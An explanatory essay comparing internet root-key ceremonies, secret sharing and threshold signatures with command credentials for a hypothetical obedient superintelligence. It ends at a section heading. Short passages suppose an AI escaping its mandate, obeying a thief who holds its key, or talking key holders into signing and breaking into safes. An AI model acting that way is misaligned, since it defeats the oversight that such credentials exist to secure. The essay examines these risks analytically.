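# Root key ceremonies, revocation and recovery as precedents for superintelligence command credentials

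## What is a command credential, and why compare it with internet root keys?

A command credential is whatever a system checks to decide whether an order comes from someone entitled to give it. Passwords and the codes that authenticate nuclear launch orders can both serve as command credentials. The strongest kind in everyday use is the digital signature, a number that a person computes from a message with a secret key and that anyone else can check without knowing the key.

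Command credentials matter for advanced AI because some safety proposals would make a very capable AI obey particular people. The extreme case is an obedient superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human that carries out the orders of whoever it recognises as its commander. Impostors and other machines would also send it messages, so it would need a test to identify those from its commander. The test would have to keep working when commanders die, resign or are robbed. If it depends on a secret, a thief can copy the secret and a fire can destroy it.

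Engineers have already faced a smaller version of this problem on the internet, where millions of machines rely on a handful of root keys. These are secret keys whose signatures the machines accept without further proof. The organisations that keep root keys make and use them in scripted, witnessed sessions (key ceremonies) and replace them from time to time. When something goes wrong, they have to tell machines to stop accepting a key (revocation), and sometimes they have to regain control after a theft or loss (recovery). They have done much of this in public, and others have documented the failures.

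### Signing an order and checking it

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, uses it to make signatures, and shares the public key freely. Someone who has only the public key can check that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one.

For example, a controller might open and close the sluice gates of a dam. Ana, who will run the dam, generates a key pair and gives the public key to the manufacturer, which writes it into the controller's permanent memory before shipping. Months later, she wants to open a gate.

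1. Ana writes the order: "Order 41, 4 May: open gate 3."
2. Her signing device runs the text through a hash function, a public recipe that boils any text down to a short number, the digest. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same digest.
3. The device combines the digest with her private key to compute the signature.
4. Ana sends the order and the signature together, over any channel, even one that strangers can read.
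5. The controller hashes the text it received, applies the stored public key to the signature, and compares the two results. If they match, it opens the gate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves three methods for such signatures in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). One of them, RSA, can be done by hand with small numbers if we leave out the padding that real schemes add. Suppose Ana's public key is the pair (33, 3), her private key is 7, and the digest of her order is 4. She computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The controller computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the digest. If somebody changes "gate 3" to "gate 5" in transit, the digest changes, say to 9, but the signature still yields 4, so the controller rejects the order.

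Ana could find the number 7 because she knew that 33 is 3 × 11. The product of the two exponents, 3 × 7 = 21, leaves remainder 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. A forger has to factor 33 first. That is easy, but the numbers in real use have hundreds of digits, and nobody has shown a way to factor those with existing computers. NIST warns that its approved methods would probably not withstand a large quantum computer. Without one, the defender has a great advantage. *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay on obedient AI, calls it extreme luck that in cryptography the attacker's work grows exponentially with the defender's. A sensible thief therefore targets the person who has the key instead of trying to break the mathematics.

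The serial number prevents old orders from being reused. Without it, anyone who recorded order 41 could send it again a week later, and the controller would accept it because the signature would still be valid. The stored public key need not be secret, as NIST points out, but its integrity must be protected. An attacker who could replace Ana's public key with their own could issue orders that the controller would accept.

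Cryptographers call a system like the controller a verifier. The public key it came with is its trust anchor, the key it accepts without proof and uses to judge all others. *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* (Abley, Schlyter and colleagues, 2025) describes a trust anchor as an entity "for which trust is assumed and not derived", and adds that the decision to trust it is always made outside the system that relies on it. In this example, the manufacturer decided that the controller would trust Ana.

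The holder of a trusted key can extend that trust to other keys. If Ana goes on leave, she can sign a statement containing the text "until 30 June, accept gate orders from this key" and her colleague Ben's public key. When Ben sends an order, the controller checks his signature against his public key, then checks Ana's signature on the statement against the anchor in its memory. This is a chain of trust, and the signed statement is a certificate.

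The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses, uses the same construction in its security extensions, known as DNSSEC. *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, Austein and colleagues, 2005) describes these extensions. A machine that looks up www.example starts from the key at the root of the directory, uses it to authenticate the key for "example", and uses that key to check the address itself. The machine must start with at least one trust anchor, and it normally has to get the first one by some secure route outside the DNS. DNSSEC classifies an answer as "bogus" if it should carry a valid signature but does not. Expired and forged signatures both fall into this category, so a failed check does not prove an attack. A verifier that takes orders would have the same trouble telling a forger from a rightful commander with an expired certificate.

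### Authentic, entitled, wise

By itself, a valid signature is evidence only that an order is authentic, meaning that it came unaltered from the purported sender. It is not evidence that the signer is entitled by law, office or agreement to issue the order, or that carrying it out is wise.

Even that evidence is conditional. NIST separates verifying a signature, which is purely mathematical, from validating it, which also requires assurance about who owns the key. NIST notes that anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature would verify against the impostor's own public key. Something else has to link the key to the person, such as a certificate or a manufacturer who met Ana. That link may no longer hold if somebody steals the key or the dam's owners dismiss her.

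Four orders to the controller show how the questions come apart:

| Order | Signature checks out | Signer entitled | Order wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana opens gate 3 ahead of a flood | yes | yes | yes |
| Ana opens gate 3 while people are working below it | yes | yes | no |
| A thief with a copy of Ana's key opens gate 3 ahead of a flood | yes | no | yes |
| Ana's lawful successor, who never received a key, opens gate 3 ahead of a flood | no | yes | yes |

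The controller's behaviour depends on the signature column alone. It opens the gate for the thief and leaves it shut for the successor.

US nuclear command separates the same questions in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the President alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, an entitlement that comes from the constitutional role of Commander in Chief. Authenticity depends on codes on a card, the "biscuit", which the President carries at all times. An earlier edition (2021) adds that the Secretary of Defense, or an officer at the Pentagon, might confirm that the order came from the President. Legality under the laws of armed conflict is a separate question. According to the 2021 edition, doubts about it would lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

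The officers at the far end of that chain could authenticate a launch order, but they could not check the state of mind of the president who gave it. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a night in a Montana launch centre when an emergency message told his crew to prepare to fire. As they took their launch keys and authentication codes out of the safe, he briefly wondered about President Nixon's state of mind. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, an officer training for the same job, after he asked his superiors how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president.

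Engineers who work on AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, run into the same limit. *HDP* (2026) proposes a signed record of what a human authorised an agent to do, but acknowledges that the record does not enforce anything, so other software has to judge whether an action falls within the authorisation. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that the agent attach, before it acts, a compact mathematical proof that the action meets stated conditions. A proof that the water level below the dam will stay under two metres would be useful, but somebody first has to write the condition in formal terms, and most of what makes an order wise or foolish is hard to write that way.

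How much this matters depends on what kind of AI takes the orders. *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment* contrasts an obedient AI with one that has ethical values of its own and helps people only as far as those values allow. The second kind might refuse a monstrous order, whoever signed it. An obedient AI leaves the commander to judge whether an order is wise, and *Machines of Faithful Obedience* accepts that training AIs to be faithful and obedient does not guarantee "that they obey good instructions". The case for obedience is that people can still correct the AI. A comment on Beren's essay, signed S.K., describes a scenario in which humanity instils values in an AI, later realises they were poor ones, and can no longer change them. If that worry leads people to build obedient AI, the credential becomes the main safeguard, because an obedient system has no reason to refuse a thief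 who presents it. GARP's *Who May Command?* (2026), a commentary from an association of risk managers, names the two dangers "rogue agency", where the machine escapes its mandate, and "obedient tyranny", where the machine obeys someone with no legitimate claim to command it.

### Theft and loss

A key can be stolen, meaning someone else also has it, or lost, meaning nobody has it. Because a key is only a number, a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so Ana might go on using hers for months without noticing the theft. She would notice a loss the next time she tried to sign.

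Theft and loss also have different consequences. After a theft, two parties can command the controller, and it cannot tell them apart. After a loss, nobody can command it, and it keeps carrying out its last order because the trust anchor in its memory still points to a key that no longer exists. A sluice gate in this state can be repaired, but if the key to an obedient superintelligence were lost, nobody could tell it to stop.

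Protecting a key against loss tends to increase the risk of exposure, and vice versa. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the classic statement of this problem. The most secure arrangement is to keep the key in one well-guarded place, such as a safe or a person's memory, but then a single accident or sudden death can make it inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places solves that problem, but each copy is another that an intruder could find or an insider could leak.

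Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a key has a 1 per cent risk of theft and a separate 1 per cent risk of destruction every year, and that what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others. With three copies, the risk of losing all of them falls to one in a million, but the risk that a thief gets at least one rises to 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3 per cent. If the key is instead divided into three parts, each with the same risks and all needed for signing, the risk of someone stealing the whole key is one in a million, but the risk of losing it is just under 3 per cent. The one-in-a-million figures would be too low if the copies or parts were kept in one building, where a single fire could destroy every copy or a single burglar could steal every part.

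Other precautions involve the same tradeoff. A device that erases its key when somebody tampers with it protects against burglars, but a clumsy repair can also erase the key. Leaving a copy in a sealed envelope with the family lawyer prevents loss if Ana dies suddenly, but gives a thief a second place to steal it from. Shamir's own remedy is to split a key into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing. This eases the tradeoff a great deal, but whoever sets k still has to decide whether to fear theft or loss more.

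### Why root keys

Most keys are certified by a higher key. If Ben loses his, Ana signs a certificate for a new one and the controller keeps working. Nobody can do the same for Ana, because hers is a root key, the private key that matches a trust anchor. If her key fails, a verifier that holds only that anchor has no higher key with which to check a replacement.

The internet's root keys have this property on a very large scale. A small group of people controls the key at the root of the DNS on behalf of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. Any machine that checks DNS signatures needs a trust anchor, and Abley and colleagues report that most operators and software vendors have chosen to rely on the one ICANN publishes. They also list ways to check that the published file is genuine. These checks show what it means in practice to have nothing above the root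 key. ICANN signs the file, but that helps only someone who already received the signing authority's public key by a trusted route. The download site has a certificate from a commercial certificate authority, a company whose signature tells browsers that a website's key is authentic, so this check depends on trusting that company's key. Some of the remaining assurance comes from software vendors informally comparing the copies they have.

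Internet root keys are a closer precedent than nuclear codes, though nuclear codes may seem closer because of the stakes. A DNS verifier acts on the result of a signature check with no person in between, which is how an obedient machine would treat its commander's signature. Nuclear orders pass through people such as Blair and Hering, who can hesitate, and governments keep many of the details secret. The comparison with DNS is still imperfect, because Arends and colleagues stress that accepting a key is ultimately a matter of local policy, so the human operator of a DNS verifier can always remove one trust anchor and install another.

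No superintelligence exists, and claims that one is near are forecasts. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* calls it "a hypothetical system" and says researchers have no agreed threshold for it. Former Google DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner told NDTV that one could be 12 to 18 months away, but described today's models as "spiky", superhuman in parts of mathematics and weak in aspects of common sense. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

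Root keys have human holders, verifiers that accept any signature that passes a mathematical check, and no higher authority to appeal to. If a superintelligence took its orders by signature, its command credential would share these features and should share the problems they cause. For example, root key holders die because they are human, and so would the holders of a command credential. Lessons that depend on the verifier being a simple machine may not carry over. A DNS verifier cannot talk a holder into signing something or break into the safe where the key is kept, but a superintelligence might. Turner names persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities that matter most in an AI that might not reliably follow human intentions.

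## How is the internet's root key made and used?

DNSSEC lets a machine check that a DNS answer came from whoever runs the name and that nobody changed it on the way. It does not hide the answer from eavesdroppers, and according to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), it cannot show which person or company is behind a name. Two keys are used for signing at the top of the directory. The zone signing key (ZSK) signs the entries in the root zone, the file that directs machines to .com, .org and the other top-level domains. The key signing key (KSK) signs only a short list of keys, including the current ZSK. Verifiers hold the public half of the KSK as their trust anchor, so its signature vouches for the ZSK much as Ana's vouched for Ben.

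The split lets the more important key stay offline. Entries in the root zone change often, so a semi-automated system signs them with the ZSK every day, while the KSK is needed only when the list of keys needs fresh signatures. The KSK is also harder to replace, because a new one has to reach every verifier on the internet, while a new ZSK needs only a signature from the KSK. Verisign engineer Duane Wessels explains in *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) that the ZSK changes every three months, while the first KSK stayed in use for eight years.

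Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an ICANN affiliate that runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), operates the KSK, while Verisign operates the ZSK and publishes the root zone. ICANN bars anyone who helps control access to one key from doing the same for the other. A corrupt group at PTI could certify a false ZSK, but it would still have to find a way to send its victims false answers, because Verisign produces the real zone and 12 organisations serve it to the public.

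### An ordinary ceremony

PTI keeps the KSK in HSMs at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. An HSM generates a key internally, signs what it receives once the right people have activated it, and releases the key only in encrypted form, for backup. ICANN requires models that pass at least level 3 of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Key ceremonies usually take place four times a year, alternating between the sites, and each one produces the signatures for the following quarter.

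1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign generates a key signing request, a file that lists the public keys for the coming quarter, and sends it to PTI over an authenticated web connection. PTI's security staff write the script.
2. On the day, a staff member called the ceremony administrator leads the session. The administrator may pass the first three security tiers alone, but needs a second employee, the internal witness, to enter the ceremony room and the safe room behind it. The same rule applies to staying inside. Crypto Officers and visitors need an escort throughout.
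3. Two more employees open the safes. Each knows the combination to only one of them. The first safe contains the HSM and a laptop, and the second contains a deposit box for each Crypto Officer. A box opens only with both the administrator's guard key and the officer's own key. Inside, in a sealed and numbered bag, is the credential that lets the officer help activate the HSM.
4. Staff start the laptop from removable media, set its clock by hand and connect it to the HSM by cable. Neither machine has a connection to any network. The HSM becomes active once it has received the credentials of three of the site's seven Crypto Officers, one after another.
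5. Staff load the request from a USB drive. The signing program checks that the ZSK has signed its own list of keys, which shows that Verisign has the private half, and displays a hash of the file as 32 ordinary words. A Verisign representative, whose identity and employment staff have checked, reads out the words computed from Verisign's own copy. For the last quarter of 2022 they began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". The others in the room compare them with the screen.
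6. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to proceed. The HSM signs nine versions of the key list, one for each ten-day slot of the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so it overlaps with the next one.
7. Three officers' credentials then deactivate the HSM, preferably ones that nobody used to activate it. Staff seal the equipment in new bags and return it to the safes. They usually send the signatures to Verisign the next day.

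Most of the rules about rooms and safes come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), and Wessels describes the signing. In any signing system, a holder who signs with a machine cannot see what the machine is signing, so a swapped file would get a valid signature. Reading the hash aloud and comparing the words lets people who trust neither the laptop nor the web connection confirm that the file is the one Verisign sent.

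ICANN signs for a whole quarter in advance, so Verisign can run the root for three months without anyone touching the KSK. ICANN holds each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins, which leaves time to repair a fault and try again. The drawback is that signatures exist before anyone needs them, so ICANN keeps the future ones confidential and lets none expire more than 180 days ahead. This timetable works because everyone knows months beforehand what the KSK will sign, but most orders to a machine that acts in the world would be harder to foresee.

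Witnesses initial the steps in the script and note the time, and the administrator records every departure from the script. According to *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (2023), a set of slides by Ondřej Filip, a Crypto Officer at Culpeper, the May 2022 session took 14 people six hours, and the April 2023 session took 19 people three and a half hours. The script for the April 2023 session ran to at least 44 pages. Members of the public can apply for one of the few places in the room or watch a live broadcast.

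Afterwards, IANA publishes enough for outsiders to retrace the session. For *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, held in El Segundo on 12 August 2026, the files include the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the laptop's operating system with a hash to check it against, and the logs from the laptop and the HSM. PTI keeps its audit records on site for at least a year, then in an archive for at least ten more.

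An accounting firm also examines the whole operation every year and issues a public report called a SOC 3. The firm must be independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor, and none of its staff may take part in controlling the key. It reviews the buildings, the handling of keys and the signatures. PTI pays for the audit, and PTI's management decides, with the auditor's advice, how to fix any problems the auditor finds. Verisign publishes a separate report on its half of the work. The latest listed in Verisign's *Legal Center* covers 2025.

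### Making KSK-2024 and destroying old keys

PTI needed two attempts to produce the successor to KSK-2017. It generated KSK-2023 at the April 2023 ceremony but never signed anything with it. A timeline presented at NOG.FI, a meeting of Finnish network operators, shows that PTI abandoned the key because the HSMs were reaching the end of their product life. ICANN then had to find other hardware. According to ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), a change to its rules allowed devices tested under a newer version of the FIPS standard, and IANA installed Thales Luna G7 HSMs to hold KSK-2024, which it generated in 2024.

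IANA's procedure creates a key in two phases. In the first, an HSM at one site generates the key pair, and staff announce the public key's fingerprint, a hash that identifies it, to the witnesses. Staff then export the public key, make encrypted backups of the private key for both sites, and load the key onto the other HSMs in the building. Couriers carry the second site's backups there. In the second phase, staff load the key onto that site's HSMs at a later ceremony.

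IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) includes rules, added in March 2024, for the Luna devices. Each site gets two backup HSMs in signed and sealed bags, which only staff with a trusted role may carry. Under IANA's procedure, couriers should not travel together, and all of them must inspect the bags on arrival. The key may not enter service until every backup has reached its safe. If PTI loses track of even one on the way, it has to treat the key as compromised and never use it. This strict rule causes little disruption at this stage, because no verifier relies on the key yet and PTI can make another.

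Outside witnesses who hear the fingerprint announced can pass it on to their own communities. Anyone who later downloads the trust anchor can compare it with that fingerprint to make sure that nobody has substituted a different key. PTI's staff could not provide this independent check themselves. IANA published KSK-2024's trust anchor in 2024 and asked software makers to start distributing it. The key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its planned first signature.

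When a new KSK takes over, PTI keeps the old private key for 30 days and then has to destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. Since the ceremonies alternate between the sites, one site's copy will normally outlast the other's by about three months. Staff erase the key with the HSM's built-in function and log the result, and IANA forbids archiving the private key. PTI also disposes of the hardware in front of witnesses. At Ceremony 62 it destroyed two HSMs from El Segundo, and IANA posted a certificate of destruction.

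Watching staff erase a device does not show witnesses that no copy of the key exists elsewhere. For that, they have to rely on the design of the HSM, which releases the key only in encrypted form, and on an unbroken record of where each backup has been.

### Who the volunteers are

Crypto Officers belong to a group called the Trusted Community Representatives, which also includes seven Recovery Key Share Holders, who would help to restore the KSK from backup, and a pool of reserves. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA chooses them from people who send in a statement of interest and excludes anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. There are 14 Crypto Officers, seven for each site, and nobody may serve at both. None of these groups controls the internet, contrary to the popular story that seven people do. Each Crypto Officer holds a metal key to a deposit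 box in a building that the officer cannot enter alone.

Filip says the criteria for choosing officers include integrity, objectivity, reputation, knowledge of DNSSEC, fluency in English, and cultural and regional diversity. ICANN checks candidates' employment, references, qualifications and, where national law allows, finances. The checks go back at least three years, and ICANN repeats them at least every five years. Filip answered the first call for volunteers in 2010 and attended the second ceremony as a witness. He learned in 2018 that he was a candidate for the reserve and in 2020 that he would replace a retiring officer, but the pandemic stopped him from travelling until May 2022. Officers are unpaid volunteers, though ICANN supports their travel, and no contract obliges them to attend.

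IANA's list shows that 29 people have occupied the 14 officers' seats since 2010. Of the original 14, only Subramanian Moonesamy of Mauritius still serves. ICANN says that officers serve limited terms, but ten of the first group stayed for 12 years or more, and no seat changed hands from 2017 through 2021. Eleven of the present officers, including all seven at Culpeper, took office in 2022 or later. Long service builds skill, but it also makes officers familiar with the staff they are supposed to watch.

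No two officers at the same site come from the same country, so one government would find it hard to pressure three of them at home. But both sites are in the United States, as are the safes, the HSMs and their backups.

### What the ceremony prevents, and what it only exposes

| Abuse | What prevents it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger forges a KSK signature | Cryptography | Little, since the signature would look genuine |
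| An insider copies the key out of an HSM | Tamper-resistant hardware | Broken seals, video |
| Three Crypto Officers try to sign without PTI | Doors and safes | Entry logs, video |
| PTI's staff try to sign without the officers | Locks on the deposit boxes | Damaged boxes, torn bags, video |
| Someone swaps the signing request | The hash comparison, if people do it carefully | The published logs |
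| Staff make an active HSM sign a false request | Software checks, which staff can override | Witnesses, video, the published logs |
| Someone puts a false entry in the root zone | Nothing in the ceremony | People who inspect the zone |

Cryptography and hardware deal with the first two abuses almost completely. The ceremony is weaker against the abuses further down the table, where the threat comes from PTI's own staff.

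Four PTI employees (an administrator, an internal witness and one person for each safe) can reach the HSM and the deposit boxes without the officers. The HSM will not activate without three officers' credentials, but those credentials are inside the boxes. The PIN adds no protection, because IANA's published policy sets it to 11223344 on every smart card. That leaves the lock on each box, and somebody with tools and enough time could presumably force three of them, though the damage would be hard to hide from the officers at the next ceremony. The HSM therefore enforces the quorum of three against anyone without the credentials, but only simple locks and the fear of discovery enforce it against PTI.

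ICANN estimates that if 5 per cent of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, the chance of finding a full set of conspirators is less than one in a million. A rough check supports this. With two people in each of the four staff positions, the chance that every position contains at least one dishonest person is about 1 in 11,000. Also requiring three dishonest officers out of seven lowers this to about 1 in 3 million. The result depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that each person's dishonesty is independent, although the staff share an employer and a single threat or court order could reach several of them at once. The other is that conspirators need willing officers, when they might only need to break into the boxes.

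The officers' consent is also broad, because they unlock the HSM for a session rather than approving each message. During Ceremony 62 the signing program ran four times in about 16 minutes, once for the planned step in the current rollover and three times for fallbacks. Those runs were all legitimate, and IANA published the logs. But an administrator who wanted an extra signature would already have an active HSM, and would need only to get a false request past the software and the people watching. ICANN has outside experts review the signing software, and anyone can download the operating system, so hidden malicious code in either would have to survive inspection, though few of the people in the room could spot it by looking at the screen.

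PTI and ICANN also control the rules, since their representatives make up the committee that writes the practice statement. The committee decides for itself whether a change is important enough to announce beforehand. After declaring a disaster, management can approve departures from the normal controls, as long as it documents them and limits them to what signing requires.

According to Wessels, the ceremony is held both to produce the signatures and to let everyone witness the process. He concedes that the word "ceremony" may seem strange for a technical task, but says it refers only to the formality of the event. The PIN protects nothing, and the volunteers do not judge the content of what the HSM signs. IANA says it invites them to "improve confidence and acceptance" of DNSSEC. The locks, the HSM and the hash comparison would work without an audience, but with one, a cheat would also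 have to fool officers from seven countries, an accounting firm and anybody who watches the footage.

The criticism that the ceremonies are theatre is stronger for the weeks between them, when no outsiders are present and evidence of a break-in would come from cameras, door logs and sealed bags that PTI looks after. Evidence is useful only if somebody can still act on it. This is realistic for the root zone, because ICANN says it can publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours, and the operators of DNS verifiers can install it. If a machine carried out an order signed with a stolen key within seconds, and accepted new trust anchors only from the thief, the witnesses would have an accurate record but no way to act on it.

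## How many holders should share a key, and how many must act together?

ICANN sets two different quorums for the same key. Any three of a site's seven Crypto Officers can activate an HSM, while IANA's policy requires five of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders to unlock a backup of the KSK. (IANA's head, Kim Davies, put the recovery figure at four in a talk at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021).) Raising a quorum makes it harder for a few dishonest holders to act together, but easier for a few absences to stop all work. The quorum also has to be enforced, whether by arithmetic, hardware or the verifier.

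### Splitting a key with arithmetic

Shamir begins *How to Share a Secret* with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each person a single number no longer than the secret.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. To require three holders, the dealer (whoever splits the key) picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, then gives each holder a different point on it. Any three holders can combine their points to work out the curve and find the secret.

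The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, meaning only the remainder after dividing by that prime counts. Suppose the prime is 17 and the secret is 5. The dealer picks 2 and 3 at random, which gives f(x) = 5 + 2x + 3x².

- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 21, which is 4 modulo 17.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 38, which is also 4.

To rebuild the secret, holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3·10 − 3·4 + 4 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 work for any parabola a + bx + cx², because the b and c terms cancel in 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), leaving a. Other trios need other multipliers. For example, holders 3, 4 and 5, whose shares are 4, 10 and 5, compute 10·4 − 15·10 + 6·5 = −80, and adding 85 (5 × 17) gives 5 again.

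A thief who has stolen shares 1 and 2 knows that the secret is 3·10 − 3·4 plus the missing share, or 18 plus the missing share, modulo 17. If the missing share is 4, the secret is 5. If it is 8, the secret is 9, and if it is 16, the secret is 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one value of the missing share, and all are equally likely because the dealer chose the curve at random, so the thief has learned nothing about the secret. If the dealer had instead cut the key's digits into three strips, a thief with two strips would have only a third of the digits left to guess.

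Real systems use primes with dozens of digits, and extra computing power does not help someone who is one share short. The guarantee covers only the shares, so a thief who could break the signature method would not need them.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same place. With 5 + 3x + x², the new shares are 9, 15 and 6. A thief who stole share 1 last year (10) and shares 2 and 3 this year (15 and 6) would compute 30 − 45 + 6 = −9, which is 8 modulo 17 instead of 5. This stops a thief from collecting shares one at a time across replacements. But any three old shares still give 5, even if their holders have left the group, so the holders have to destroy them. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only when the executive has made it inaccessible "even to himself".

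### Rebuilding the key, unlocking a device, or signing in pieces

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert cards into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and erases the key. The scheme is weakest while the device contains the whole key, because someone who has tampered with the device can copy the key then and sign without the executives afterwards. ICANN uses secret sharing only for its backups, which it had never needed to restore by the time of Davies's talk.

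For ordinary signing, ICANN's officers unlock a hardware security module (HSM) that already contains the key. VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) describes the hardware the company used at the time. Each holder has a PIN and a plastic key containing a chip with a serial number. The HSM signs once it has counted enough plastic keys from a group of at most 16 holders, and the same rule applies to every copy of the private key. The plastic keys contain no part of the private key, so stealing all of them and the PINs would not let a thief sign without the HSM, but a thief who defeated the HSM's tamper protection would not need the holders.

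Threshold signatures avoid both weaknesses because the holders sign together without ever assembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method. To make a Schnorr signature, the signer multiplies the key by a number derived from the message and adds a fresh random number. Because this involves only multiplying and adding, each holder can compute part of the signature from their own share of the key.

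Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 from the example want to sign an order, and hashing gives the number 2. Someone with the whole key, 5, and the random number 10 would compute 10 + 2·5 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. The three holders get the same answer separately:

1. Holder 1 picks the random number 6 and computes 6 + 2·3·10 = 66, which is 15.
2. Holder 2 picks 1 and computes 1 − 2·3·4 = −23, which is 11.
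3. Holder 3 picks 3 and computes 3 + 2·1·4 = 11.
4. A coordinator adds 15, 11 and 11 to get 37, which is 3.

The three random numbers add up to 10, and each one hides its holder's share from the coordinator. The real protocol has two rounds. In the first, each signer picks two random numbers and publishes a commitment to each, a value that fixes the number without revealing it. In the second, each signer receives the message and everyone's commitments and returns its part of the signature. Using two random numbers instead of one protects against forgery attacks that worked on some earlier schemes. Even a corrupt coordinator working with k − 1 corrupt holders cannot forge a signature.

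The verifier needs no changes, because the result looks like an ordinary signature by one person. For the same reason, the verifier cannot detect which holders signed, or whether a quorum signed or a thief rebuilt the whole key and signed alone.

Connolly and colleagues set several conditions. A holder who uses the same random number twice can expose the key. A single holder can spoil the signature by sending a faulty part, although the coordinator can identify that holder and leave them out next time. The method would not survive a large quantum computer, and ICANN could not use it for the present KSK, which is an RSA key. Either a trusted dealer creates the shares and must then delete the key, or the holders generate their shares jointly so that nobody ever has the whole key. A dealer who secretly kept a copy could sign without the quorum.

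With threshold signatures, each holder's contribution applies to one particular message, while ICANN's officers unlock an HSM for a whole session. Threshold signers can therefore refuse individual messages, but this helps only if they look at what they are signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages".

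### Collusion against absence

At the 2021 workshop, Steve Crocker, a former chair of ICANN's board, asked Davies where the quorum numbers had come from. He saw them as a balance between two risks. If too few people must take part, they can conspire, and if everyone must, a single absence stops the work. In 2025, for example, the International Association for Cryptologic Research lost the result of its own election because all three trustees were needed and one had lost a key.

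Crocker suggested working backwards from the risk people would accept, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion for collusion, and one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for absence. He had once tried this for a simple k-of-n group and found that the numbers would have to be "enormously bigger" to give people the protection they might want. He gave neither his inputs nor his result, so the calculation is worth redoing with explicit assumptions.

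Suppose that each of seven holders is absent 10 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of being corruptible, and that these events are independent. Absences block a 3-of-7 quorum only when at least five holders are missing. The chance of exactly five absences is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², or about 0.017 per cent, where 21 is the number of ways to choose five holders from seven. The chance of six or seven absences adds very little.

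| Quorum | Chance that absences block it | Chance that a corrupt quorum exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 7% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 3 in 10 million |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 2 in a billion |
| 7 of 7 | 52% | 1 in 100 trillion |

Raising the quorum from three of seven holders to five makes a corrupt quorum about 16,000 times less likely and a blocked session about 150 times more likely. At four ceremonies a year, a 5-of-7 rule would block one about every ten years, and a 3-of-7 rule about every 1,400 years. These figures make ICANN's two quorums look reasonable. ICANN needs signatures every quarter, so it accepts a lower quorum for signing and also relies on doors, safes and witnesses. Recovery is rare and can wait for people to travel, so its quorum can be higher.

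A group of seven holders does not meet even the looser pair of Crocker's targets, because a 3-of-7 rule is too weak against collusion and a 4-of-7 rule fails too often because of absences. The next table gives the smallest groups that meet both targets.

| Each holder absent | Each holder corruptible | Targets of 1 in 1,000 for absence and 1 in a million for collusion | Targets of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion |
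|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| 10% | 5% | 7 of 12 | 11 of 19 |
| 20% | 5% | 8 of 17 | 12 of 25 |

In its own estimate of conspiracy, ICANN assumes that 5 per cent of people are dishonest. On that assumption, the group would have to be about two to four times its present size, which is awkward for an organisation that flies people to ceremonies but not enormous. Crocker's stronger claim would need more pessimistic assumptions. The main difficulty is the assumptions themselves because, as he pointed out, ICANN has more than ten years of data on absence and none on collusion. The 1 per cent and 5 per cent figures are guesses, so the group size calculated from them is no more reliable.

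### When holders fail together

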